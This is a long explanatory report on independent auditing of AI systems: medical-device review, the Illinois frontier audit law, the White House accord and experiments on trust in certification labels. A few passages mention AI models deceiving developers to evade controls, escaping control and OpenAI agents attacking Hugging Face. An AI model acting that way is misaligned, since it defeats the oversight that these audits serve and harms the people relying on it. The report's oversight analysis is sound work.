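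An experiment in pollution auditing provides good evidence that changing how auditors are hired, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment made these changes together, it does not show how much each one contributed.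 Assessing a language model is also much harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, and better incentives will not help an auditor who does not know what to measure.

Developers who expect bad results can stay out of an opt-in scheme. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments make audits harder to avoid by requiring them for the AI they buy, especially for health and defence.

The proposal also includes rules for the auditors themselves. They would have to disclose their financial relationships, and anyone moving between an AI company and an audit firm, in either direction, would have to observe a cooling-off period. An accreditation programme would certify auditors at several levels and by speciality. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, would oversee them. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards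 would need government approval.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels to show how much an audit can establish. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest level, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company.

| Level | Status | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|
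| AAL-1 | The best of current practice | All frontier AI, as a starting point |
| AAL-2 | A near-term goal, with more private information and less reliance on the company's statements | Developers closest to the state of the art |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | Pilot projects and research |

Labels like "AAL-2" would have made the difference between METR's October and November reports on Anthropic easier to see. But they describe how thorough an audit is, and a dangerous system could be audited thoroughly, so a buyer who took "AAL-2" to mean "fairly safe" would be making a serious mistake.

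Stronger audits cost more. The OpenAI investigation used about $400,000 of computing on one week of activity, excluding salaries. A frontier developer can easily afford that, but a small medical company may not be able to. A $300,000 audit would add $1,000 per customer to the price of a product used by 300 hospitals, and $30,000 per customer to the price of one used by ten. If the law required the same audit for both, the smaller company might leave the market, even if it had the better model.

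Expertise is scarcer than money. Many of the people best able to evaluate frontier models have worked at the companies that build them, or have close friends there. A two-year cooling-off period would make auditors more independent, but it would also exclude people with recent knowledge of a field that changes a lot in two years. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit firms form consortia or subcontract specialised work. This would use the available experts more efficiently but would not add to their number, and readers of an audit would have to check more organisations for ties to AI companies.

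Auditors are also hard to discipline when there are few of them. Andersen's collapse reduced the world's five largest accounting firms to four, and regulators have had reason to avoid losing another. If only two or three organisations can audit a frontier model, revoking one's accreditation could leave some developers without an auditor, so a threat to revoke it would not be very believable.

The industry may also come to control the bodies meant to oversee it, because it supplies most of their money and experts. The Federation of American Scientists worries about political influence as well, and thinks recent Supreme Court decisions will make federal agencies less independent. A clearinghouse under direct government oversight might therefore protect auditors from developers but expose them to pressure from whichever party is in power.

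The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An employer that passes such an audit can truthfully advertise the result, which may make it harder for a rejected applicant to get a complaint taken seriously.

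A regulator could test whether auditors deserve their accreditation by having other people repeat some of their measurements, as in Gujarat, or by secretly giving them systems with planted faults to examine. Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund studies of audit quality and publish the results. If those studies included planted faults, a hospital could see how many an auditor had missed before relying on that auditor's certificate.

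## Which high-stakes systems must be inspected by law?

The developer of the pneumonia model cannot sell it in the United States or the European Union until an outside body has examined evidence about it. Inspection of medical devices has been compulsory for decades. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic could have refused METR access. In early December 2026, most plans for auditing frontier models were voluntary, had not yet started or existed only in bills.

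### How the FDA reviews medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the developer argues that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The developer of the pneumonia model might choose an older chest X-ray program for comparison and submit a description of its software and results from its own tests. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk go through the De Novo process, and the riskiest devices need full approval, which requires stronger clinical evidence.

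FDA reviewers do not work for the developer, and they can demand more evidence or refuse clearance. But they mostly examine documents and do not normally run the model on X-rays of their own choosing or study its weights, so they depend on the developer's results. The comparison with an older product can also hide a weakness that both products share. If nobody tested the older program on patients over 80, the new one can match its record without anyone learning how either performs on those patients.

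The FDA publishes a short summary of each clearance and keeps a public list of AI devices, which passed 1,200 entries in 2025. A summary may give the overall miss rate but not the rate for each scanner or age group.

Developers can also ask the FDA to clear a plan that describes the updates they expect to make and how they will test them. If version 3.2 of the pneumonia model stays within the plan, the developer can release it without another review, and nobody outside the company has to check the new test results first.

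### Clinical software that the FDA does not review

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports doctors' decisions. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with ordinary medical information, make recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional independently review the basis for each one. The pneumonia model fails the first condition, so it needs clearance. A program that reads a patient's notes, lists suitable antibiotics and gives its reasons may not need clearance.

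The exemption legally allows a clinician's understanding to replace outside inspection. It works only if doctors review the reasons, and busy doctors may not.

It has been unclear whether sepsis prediction tools need FDA review. Hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model without any. The FDA's 2022 guidance indicated that it regarded such software as a device, and in April 2024 it authorised a competing product, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore. One hospital could therefore be predicting sepsis with a tool the FDA had reviewed while another used one it had not. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its approach to some software that gives doctors a single recommendation.

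General-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside the system too. Many people ask them about symptoms, but that alone does not make a chatbot a medical device.

### Notified bodies and the EU's AI Act

In the EU, software that informs a diagnosis usually needs a certificate from a notified body. Most notified bodies are private companies with an official licence to audit, and the developer hires and pays them.

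The body checks how the developer manages quality and reviews technical files on its products, though it may review only a sample of the files for medium-risk devices. It returns at least once a year and makes an unannounced visit at least once every five years. Its full report stays confidential. The law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and the highest-risk devices, so the pneumonia model would probably not need one. This helps explain why researchers found so little public information about the 14 European radiology products.

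The AI Act would give notified bodies stronger powers. As adopted in 2024, it classes AI medical devices as high-risk if they need a notified body's assessment. The body could see the training data, and it could run its own tests if the developer's were unsatisfactory. If all other reasonable methods had failed, it could demand access to the model's weights. Few other laws provide for white-box inspection so explicitly.

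These requirements do not apply to medical devices yet. A 2026 amendment moved the start date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A separate European Commission proposal from December 2025 would leave most of the requirements to medical device law instead.

### Voluntary schemes for hospitals

American hospitals can ask for more evidence than the FDA requires, and several organisations offer to help. Haywood reports in *Setting the Standard* that the accreditation body URAC launched the first nationwide certification programme for health care AI in September 2025. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, has worked with an industry group, the Coalition for Health AI, on guidance for using AI. The guidance advises hospitals to test tools locally and monitor them, but hospitals do not lose accreditation for ignoring it. The coalition also planned a network of private "assurance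 laboratories" to test models, but no US law requires developers to use these laboratories.

The word "certified" can mean different things in this market. DirectTrust bases its certification on a federal framework for managing AI risks, while the American Board of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine certifies health professionals, according to Haywood. A hospital could employ a certified doctor who uses a model that nobody outside the developer has tested.

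### The Illinois audit law

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these audits for companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The Act does not cover models trained with less computing, however capable they are.

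These companies will have to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition would not cover a chatbot that gave thousands of patients the wrong drug dose, one at a time.

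From 1 January 2028, each company must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has complied. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The company still chooses the auditor and can switch to another the next year. The Act does not expressly stop an auditor from also selling advice to the same client, whereas US law bars financial auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit.

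The auditor can see everything "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the company published. The company may require the auditor to work at its offices and take no notes or copies. The Act doesn't mention access to the model's weights or require any test of the model. An auditor might argue that checking a claim about what the model can do requires testing the model, and the company might reply that its own records are enough.

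The auditor mainly checks whether the company followed its framework and described its risks honestly. The framework has to cover ten topics, such as cybersecurity and the risks of using models inside the company, but the Act sets no maximum level of risk, so a company with weak safeguards could still pass. The audit would be more useful if a company had promised to finish certain tests before releasing a model and then skipped them, because the report would have to describe and explain the deviation if it was material.

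The company has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it generally has to say what kind of information it removed and why. An Illinois developer will have no right to veto the review entirely, as Anthropic could have done with METR's October review.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company that needs an audit, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

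It is also unclear who will do the audits. The Act calls for audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but there are no agreed standards for frontier safety. The column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the required auditors as a profession that does not exist.

### Other laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also require large developers to publish safety frameworks. The law firm Cooley (2026) explains that both laws rely on the developers' own documents. According to another law firm, Latham & Watkins, neither has anything like the Illinois audit. Under the California law, no independent auditor has to check whether a company keeps the promises in its framework.

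Two more Californian laws, passed in 2026, may help create the missing auditing profession. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that SB 813 asks a state agency to bring experts and interested groups together to write standards for auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering audits. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of how the state could license auditors, which could lead to a bill in 2027. None of the three measures requires a developer to have an audit. Transparency Coalition campaigned for such laws and advised legislators on several of them, so its optimism about their effects deserves some caution.

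The EU instead gives a regulator the power to inspect. Since August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can do this when a developer's documents are not enough to show whether the developer has complied, or to investigate serious risks. The developer would not pay these experts, but the law does not guarantee that any particular model will be evaluated in this way.

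### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed an accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection. A company should have:

1. controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
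2. an internal team that checks those controls
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work
4. a committee of independent directors that receives the findings and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The Illinois auditor mainly checks compliance with a framework, while the accord's auditor is supposed to check whether the controls work, which is closer to what the public wants to know. But the accord is not legally binding. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Under the four layers, the auditor reports its findings to the board, but the layers do not include publishing them.

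Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. There is no deadline for finishing an audit. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their controls, so the auditors may start a month before they have definite standards to check the controls against.

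Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter qualifications, but the objection is sound. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, have it assess only the safest ones, and still claim to have an external auditor.

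The federal government also examines some models itself. Under an executive order from June 2026, it can vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees, according to Newsday. Officials finished the framework for these reviews by August, but the White House would not tell Semafor whether it would publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release it. Without the framework, outsiders who learned that a model had been reviewed would not know what the reviewers had looked for.

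The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, would require large developers to have an annual independent audit and publish a redacted report. Their frameworks would also have to meet federal minimum requirements (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). That would partly close the gap in the Illinois law that lets companies set their own standards. OpenAI supports the audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

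An earlier draft from June went further in one respect. It would have required developers to hire auditors licensed through a federal centre, and those auditors would also "ensure the adequacy of the framework and procedures", according to a summary quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. Such an auditor could fail a company for having a weak policy.

Both versions would limit what states can do. The June draft would have overridden certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would create a single national standard for auditing and reporting catastrophic risk. Developers would not have to satisfy fifty sets of rules, but a weak federal audit could replace a stronger state one. House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had received a full House vote by mid-September,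 according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023. Local Law 144 covers tools that score or rank candidates and substantially assist or replace a human decision. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

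The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and for each racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 30% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 0.20 / 0.30, or about 0.67. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67 has complied and may keep using the tool, though it could be sued under other laws. The audit does not cover age or disability, or test whether the tool chooses people who are good at the job.

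For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. So at most 5% of these employers had published an audit that a determined applicant could find.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such software and others may have decided that theirs did not "substantially assist" a decision. The employer makes that judgement, and an outsider cannot check it without seeing how the employer hires. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing report may mean that the employer broke the law or that the law did not apply. An employer that expects a bad result also has a reason to decide that the law does not cover its tool.

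The city did little to find out which explanation was right. It relied mainly on complaints, but rejected applicants seldom know that software ranked them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department in charge had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

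The Illinois law avoids some of these problems. It covers a handful of very large companies, identified by revenue and computing power, which are easier to establish than how much a manager relied on a score. But enforcing either law requires officials who can recognise a poor audit. If the Illinois attorney general only checks that each company has posted a report on its website, every company could comply without the state learning much about the models.

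### Why Britain started with the market

Britain has no general law requiring outside audits of AI. The government chose to help the audit industry grow first, as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) explains. The industry had about 524 companies in 2024 and contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy, but independent firms were a relatively small part of it. The department thought the industry's contribution could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed the obstacles to using AI, which would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years.

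The roadmap identified shortages of skills, agreed standards and access to information about the systems under audit. The government planned to bring experts together to develop professional qualifications and a code of ethics, and promised an £11 million fund for new auditing methods. The government considered the standards too immature for a full system of official accreditation.

A good argument for this order is that if a law demands audits before competent auditors exist, companies will buy whatever is available, and the public may take poor audits for good ones. Illinois has tried to reduce this risk by allowing about 18 months between signing its law and starting the audits. The weakness of the British approach is that an industry that relies on voluntary customers may grow mainly by serving companies that expect to pass their audits. The Starmer government, which published the roadmap,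 left office in 2026.

### Would the public learn of a failure?

The table shows what the public could learn if a system fails an inspection, or if it passes and then does harm.

| Scheme | Status in early December 2026 | After a failed inspection | After harm in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA review | In force | Usually nothing, but the product stays off the market | Public injury reports and recalls |
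| EU notified bodies | In force | Little, but a new product stays off the market | Safety notices |
| New York City hiring law | In force | A low impact ratio, if the employer publishes it | Nothing further |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No inspection | Anonymous yearly summaries |
| Illinois law | Audits start in 2028 | A redacted report of material deviations | Anonymous yearly summaries from 2029 |
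| White House accord | Voluntary | Nothing guaranteed | Nothing guaranteed |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | A redacted report | Depends on the final text |

Keeping failed inspections secret does less harm in medicine, because a new device that the FDA refuses to clear never reaches patients. Frontier models and hiring tools may already be in use when auditors inspect them, so the people who depend on them get no warning if a failure is kept secret.

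Medicine also has the most open system for reporting harm. Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and the agency publishes these reports in a database. But somebody has to suspect the software before a report can be made. When the pneumonia model misses a case, the doctor may record an ordinary misdiagnosis, and neither the patient nor the manufacturer may learn that the model was involved.

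The public may not hear of an incident involving a frontier model even if the developer reports it promptly. Illinois will give developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Illinois General Assembly exempted these reports from freedom of information requests, and the state's yearly summaries will not name the companies.

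Many serious incidents may not have to be reported under the Illinois law. Three of the four kinds it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If the law had applied in July 2026, OpenAI could have argued that its agents' attack on Hugging Face did not meet that definition, and the state might not have received even a confidential report.

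## Do people trust inspected systems more?

Patients usually learn at most that a system passed its inspection. To find out whether knowing this raises trust, researchers describe imaginary AI systems to people, some with an approval or a certification label and some without. Patients tend to prefer systems with official approval. Among the general public, labels raised trust a good deal in some experiments and not at all in others.

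### How patients weigh approval against accuracy

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to imagine that they had a rash, which might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. At a clinic, a booth would photograph the rash and an AI model would make an initial diagnosis. Each respondent saw two versions of this visit side by side, chose one, and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis. They did this six times with different pairs, for a total of 36,000 imaginary visits.

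This design, called a conjoint experiment, randomly varies several features at once. In one pair, the first visit had a clinician present and an AI that was better than a specialist, but no FDA approval. The second had FDA approval but no clinician, and its AI was about as good as a general practitioner. One person's choice is little evidence of the effect of approval, because the visits also differ in other ways. Over thousands of pairs those other differences even out, so if people choose approved visits more often, approval is the reason.

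Respondents were 11.1 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the AI had FDA approval. They had to choose half of all the visits, and about half had approval, so they must have chosen about 56% of the approved visits and 44% of the others.

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
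| AI about as good as a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | Worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | +11.9 |
| FDA approval | No approval | +11.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No certification | +11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | +7.8 |

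The ratings of trust followed much the same pattern.

Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most, and that performing better than a specialist was nearly three times as important as FDA approval. But that ratio is based on a comparison with an AI worse than a general practitioner, which few clinics would want to use. Moving from an AI as good as a general practitioner to one better than a specialist added 13.4 points, not much more than approval did. Moving from the same starting point to an AI as good as a specialist added 5.7 points, about half as much as approval.

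The respondents could also take the stated performance as true. A real patient who reads that a model is "better than a specialist" has only the developer's word for it unless somebody has checked. The experiment treated performance and certification as separate features, but in practice a main use of certification is to make performance claims believable. Certification may therefore matter more to patients than these figures suggest.

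The Mayo Clinic, a prestigious US hospital group, represented the proposed national assurance laboratories. Its certification affected respondents as much as FDA approval did. Certification by a new laboratory without a famous name might have less effect. Certification by the local hospital had the smallest effect, although the case of Epic's sepsis tool showed how much a local check can matter.

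Respondents preferred an AI trained on representative data, but they favoured one trained on "a disproportionately white, male, and wealthy dataset" neither more nor less than one with no information about its data. Perhaps people assume the worst when they hear nothing, or perhaps they did not see why the makeup of the data would affect their diagnosis. An auditor who reported that a real product was trained on such skewed data might not put many patients off.

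These are stated choices by people who had no rash, no long wait for an appointment and no doctor recommending one of the options. The method also gives an average effect for each feature, so it cannot show whether FDA approval and Mayo Clinic certification together would add 22 points or much less. Few patients see such information, let alone for two systems side by side.

### What patients look for on a label

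The other main experiment on patients tested labels for a smartwatch app that uses AI to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause blood clots. For *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recruited 340 US adults who had seen a primary care doctor or heart specialist in the past three years. The participants compared 16 pairs of labels and, for each pair, said which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use.

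| Difference between the labels | Effect on trust (percentage points) | Effect on willingness to use (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions regulatory approval | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| High rather than low accuracy | +16.6 | +14.9 |
| Mentions that a health professional checks the results | +15.5 | +17.9 |
| Mentions the benefit over usual care | +14.1 | +15.6 |
| Opt-in rather than opt-out data sharing | +9.0 | +10.9 |
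| Mentions endorsement by experts | +7.3 | +9.0 |
| External rather than internal validation | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| Proactive rather than reactive safety auditing | +0.1 | +0.7 |

Approval had the largest effect on trust but only the fourth largest on willingness to use the device. The experiment found no clear difference between the effects of the two kinds of safety auditing.

The last two rows come closest to measuring whether patients care how a system was inspected, and they show little sign that patients do. But every label mentioned some kind of validation and some kind of auditing, and the experiment compared two versions of each, so it does not show what would happen if a label mentioned neither. Zhu and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "tested and evaluated" may have reassured people whichever version they saw. Participants also read in the instructions that their own health care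 provider had recommended the device, which may have made the details seem less important.

In a second experiment, the same people saw four labels one at a time and rated each device. Approval multiplied the odds of a higher intention-to-use rating by 1.73. If half of the participants would otherwise have said they were likely to use the device, this would raise the share to 63%. Approval also reduced doubts about the device and made people less inclined to seek a second opinion. This last effect could be harmful as well as helpful, since a second opinion can catch a wrong result even from an approved device.

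Approval had a weaker estimated effect on the most direct question, whether participants would trust the device's results. The estimated factor was 1.26, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.98 to 1.64, so there may have been no effect. The analysis may also have understated any effect, because it controlled for how credible participants found the label, and approval had made the label more credible.

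Approval raised trust by 25.1 points among people who were good at reading health information, but by only 13.6 points among those who were less good at it. Willingness to use the device rose by 19.9 and 5.8 points, respectively. About 78% of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, so the average increases across all patients would probably be smaller.

In interviews for *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, Yoo, Stroud and colleagues (2025) showed 18 patients labels for two heart-related tools, one described as cleared by the FDA and the other as not authorised by it. Half of the patients mentioned this information as a reason to trust a tool more or less. One said that the missing approval had "taken a lot of the wind out of my sails". Many did not understand "510(k)", the official term for the clearance, but were reassured that the FDA had looked at the tool. Some seemed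 to stop considering the tool's other qualities once they saw that it had approval.

### Experiments in which labels raised trust

Several experiments have tested certification labels on the general public. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 Swiss adults, matched to the population by age and gender. Each person picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison), then rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. The researchers then introduced a real label, the Digital Trust Label, and asked them to rate both systems again, assuming both had earned it.

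Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the systems also rose, by 8 points for high-stakes uses and 5 for low-stakes ones. The label has 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. In separate interviews with 12 people, some objected that it did not cover how accurate a system was, and some worried that it could lead to "blind trust". In the survey, only 55% thought the label addressed their concerns about AI.

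This design probably exaggerates the effect. No comparison group gave two ratings without seeing a label, so we can't tell how much the ratings would have changed anyway. Between the two ratings, the researchers asked participants whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision. About 71% said yes, and saying so may have made them feel they should raise their second rating. The foundation that owns the label paid a small part of the costs, but the researchers report that it had no role in the design or analysis.

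The three experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes* by de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) avoid the main problem by showing the label to a randomly chosen group and comparing their ratings with other people's. The first two experiments used an imaginary system, MyJob, that decides which job applicants to interview. In the first, with 128 people, the label raised belief in the system's competence by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale. In the second, with 232 people, a simple label raised it by 2.06 points, and a label that also listed the EU expert group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised it by 2.63.

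It is unclear why the simple label had twice the effect in the second experiment as in the first. Both used volunteers recruited through social media and direct messages. The third experiment is more reliable, with 846 participants recruited to match the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. In that experiment, the detailed label raised participants' belief in the system's competence by about 0.8 points and their intention to use it by about 0.6.

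The label also made people in the third experiment more likely to agree with statements about the system's goodwill and integrity, such as that it "cares about my well-being". This effect was at least as large as the effect on perceived competence. The label gave them no reason to think that software cares about anyone. They seem to have taken it as a sign that the system was good in general, so it is hard to know exactly what they trusted the system to do.

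### Experiments in which labels made no difference

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that labels generally had no effect on trust in an AI system, but people who trusted the institution behind the label did trust the system more. A label from a respected issuer may increase trust, or some people may be more trusting of both institutions and AI systems.

A label also failed to raise trust in a lower-stakes setting. *Explained or Certified?*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI of somebody else's research, describes an experiment in which 436 people used an AI system that recommended breakfasts. Average trust was 3.86 with a newly invented label and 3.89 without one. Explaining how the system worked improved people's understanding but did not significantly raise their trust.

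In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger form of assurance. In a German-language online study, they asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much of it an adviser should invest. One group had an AI adviser and was told nothing about its quality. A second group's AI adviser had a certificate from TÜV, an organisation Germans know well for its car inspections. A third group was told that its AI adviser had been verified by a formal mathematical proof. Such a proof can guarantee that a system has a certain property for every possible input, for example that it never recommends a risky portfolio to a cautious client. The fourth group had a human adviser.

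| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average sum invested | Median sum invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI with TÜV certificate | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI with formal proof | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof raised trust, though people with the verified adviser felt they had a clearer idea of how it worked.

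The results for the amount invested are less clear. The group with the verified AI invested about €4,300 more on average than the group with no information, but individual investments varied so much that the difference could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval from about €3,000 less to €12,000 more. The experiment was too small to show whether the proof affected how much people invested.

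### Why the results conflict

The experiments used different scales, so the table converts the changes in trust to a scale of 0 to 100. This allows only a rough comparison.

| Experiment | Change in trust with a label |
|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues, high-stakes uses | +9 |
| Scharowski and colleagues, low-stakes uses | +7 |
| De Almeida and colleagues, first experiment | +16 |
| De Almeida and colleagues, second experiment, simple label | +34 |
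| De Almeida and colleagues, third experiment | +13 |
| Tausch and colleagues, TÜV certificate | −3 |
| OwnYourAI's summary | About 0 |

For de Almeida and colleagues, these figures refer to belief in the system's competence.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the conflicting results. The 95% confidence interval for the TÜV certificate runs from a fall in trust of about 8 points to a rise of about 3, so the certificate almost certainly did less to raise trust than the labels in the successful experiments.

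The issuer's reputation probably matters, as the results on patients and the exception in *In seal we trust?* suggest. When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award a label, 49% of answers were the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company. But reputation cannot explain why TÜV, a household name in Germany, had no effect, while a label from an unnamed foundation had a large effect in the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues.

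The stakes do not explain much either. The breakfast label that failed involved a low-stakes choice, but investing an inheritance is a serious decision. De Almeida and colleagues randomly assigned people to high-stakes systems for job and university applications or low-stakes systems for recommending music and television series. The label worked about equally well in both groups.

Scharowski and colleagues found that the label increased trust more for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones, but trust in high-stakes uses started lower and had more room to rise. For both, the increase was a little under a fifth of the gap between the first rating and 100.

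Tausch and colleagues mention a "tipping point" above which labels add nothing because people already trust the system enough, but this does not fit the figures well. Without a label, trust in their AI adviser was equivalent to 54 out of 100. In de Almeida and colleagues' third experiment, the comparable figure was 55, and the label worked.

The wording looks like a better explanation. Tausch and colleagues told participants that an outside body had tested the adviser, FinBot, and that it met the necessary standards, but added that this "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". They gave a similar warning about the limits of the formal proof. De Almeida and colleagues told people that experts had checked a system against criteria for trustworthy AI, then asked whether they trusted it. If the warning made the difference, much of a label's effect depends on leaving its limits unstated.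 None of these experiments tested this by showing the same label with and without the warning.

Trust also depends on what people hear about systems without a label. In the conjoint experiment, respondents read that a system did not have FDA approval, and in their third experiment de Almeida and colleagues told participants that the other systems had no certification label. Some of the difference may therefore arise because people trust a system less when they learn that it lacks approval or a label. Hospital patients are more likely to hear nothing either way. This loss of trust cannot explain the whole difference, because the label also worked in de Almeida and colleagues' first experiment, where the other group saw no label.

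De Almeida and colleagues also report that people rate unlabelled systems lower when they encounter a labelled one as well. Participants who rated both kinds scored the unlabelled system about 0.3 points lower for competence than people who saw no labels. However, half of these participants saw the unlabelled system first, and the order made no significant difference. If seeing the label had caused the drop, the drop should have been larger among those who saw the labelled system first.

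Inspection can also lower trust when its results appear as a graded label. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with a traffic-light label for trustworthiness. People trusted products with higher grades more and would pay more for them. They rated products without a label about the same as those with a middle grade. A developer that expects a low grade would therefore do better without a label, which a voluntary scheme would allow.

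Finally, the way researchers measure trust affects the result. In the first experiment by Zhu and colleagues, external validation gave a device a small advantage when people compared two labels, but had no detectable effect when the same people rated labels one at a time. Comparing two options draws attention to any difference between them, even one people would otherwise hardly notice. Patients seldom choose between two AI systems, so the smaller effects in these comparisons may not appear in a clinic.

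### What participants knew about the inspection

Participants in these studies learned very little about what the inspectors had done. In the conjoint experiment, they saw only "yes" or "no" beside a question such as whether the AI had FDA approval. De Almeida and colleagues described a panel of experts and a set of criteria, but not what the panel had examined. No participant was told that an outsider had studied a model's weights or activations. Bracic and colleagues described the training data but did not say who had checked the description.

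The evidence is therefore about approvals and labels, and may not apply to deeper inspection. Americans have known the FDA for decades as the agency that approves their medicines, so its name may reassure them even though its reviewers seldom test an AI model themselves. A new audit firm could inspect a model far more thoroughly and still be less convincing to patients.

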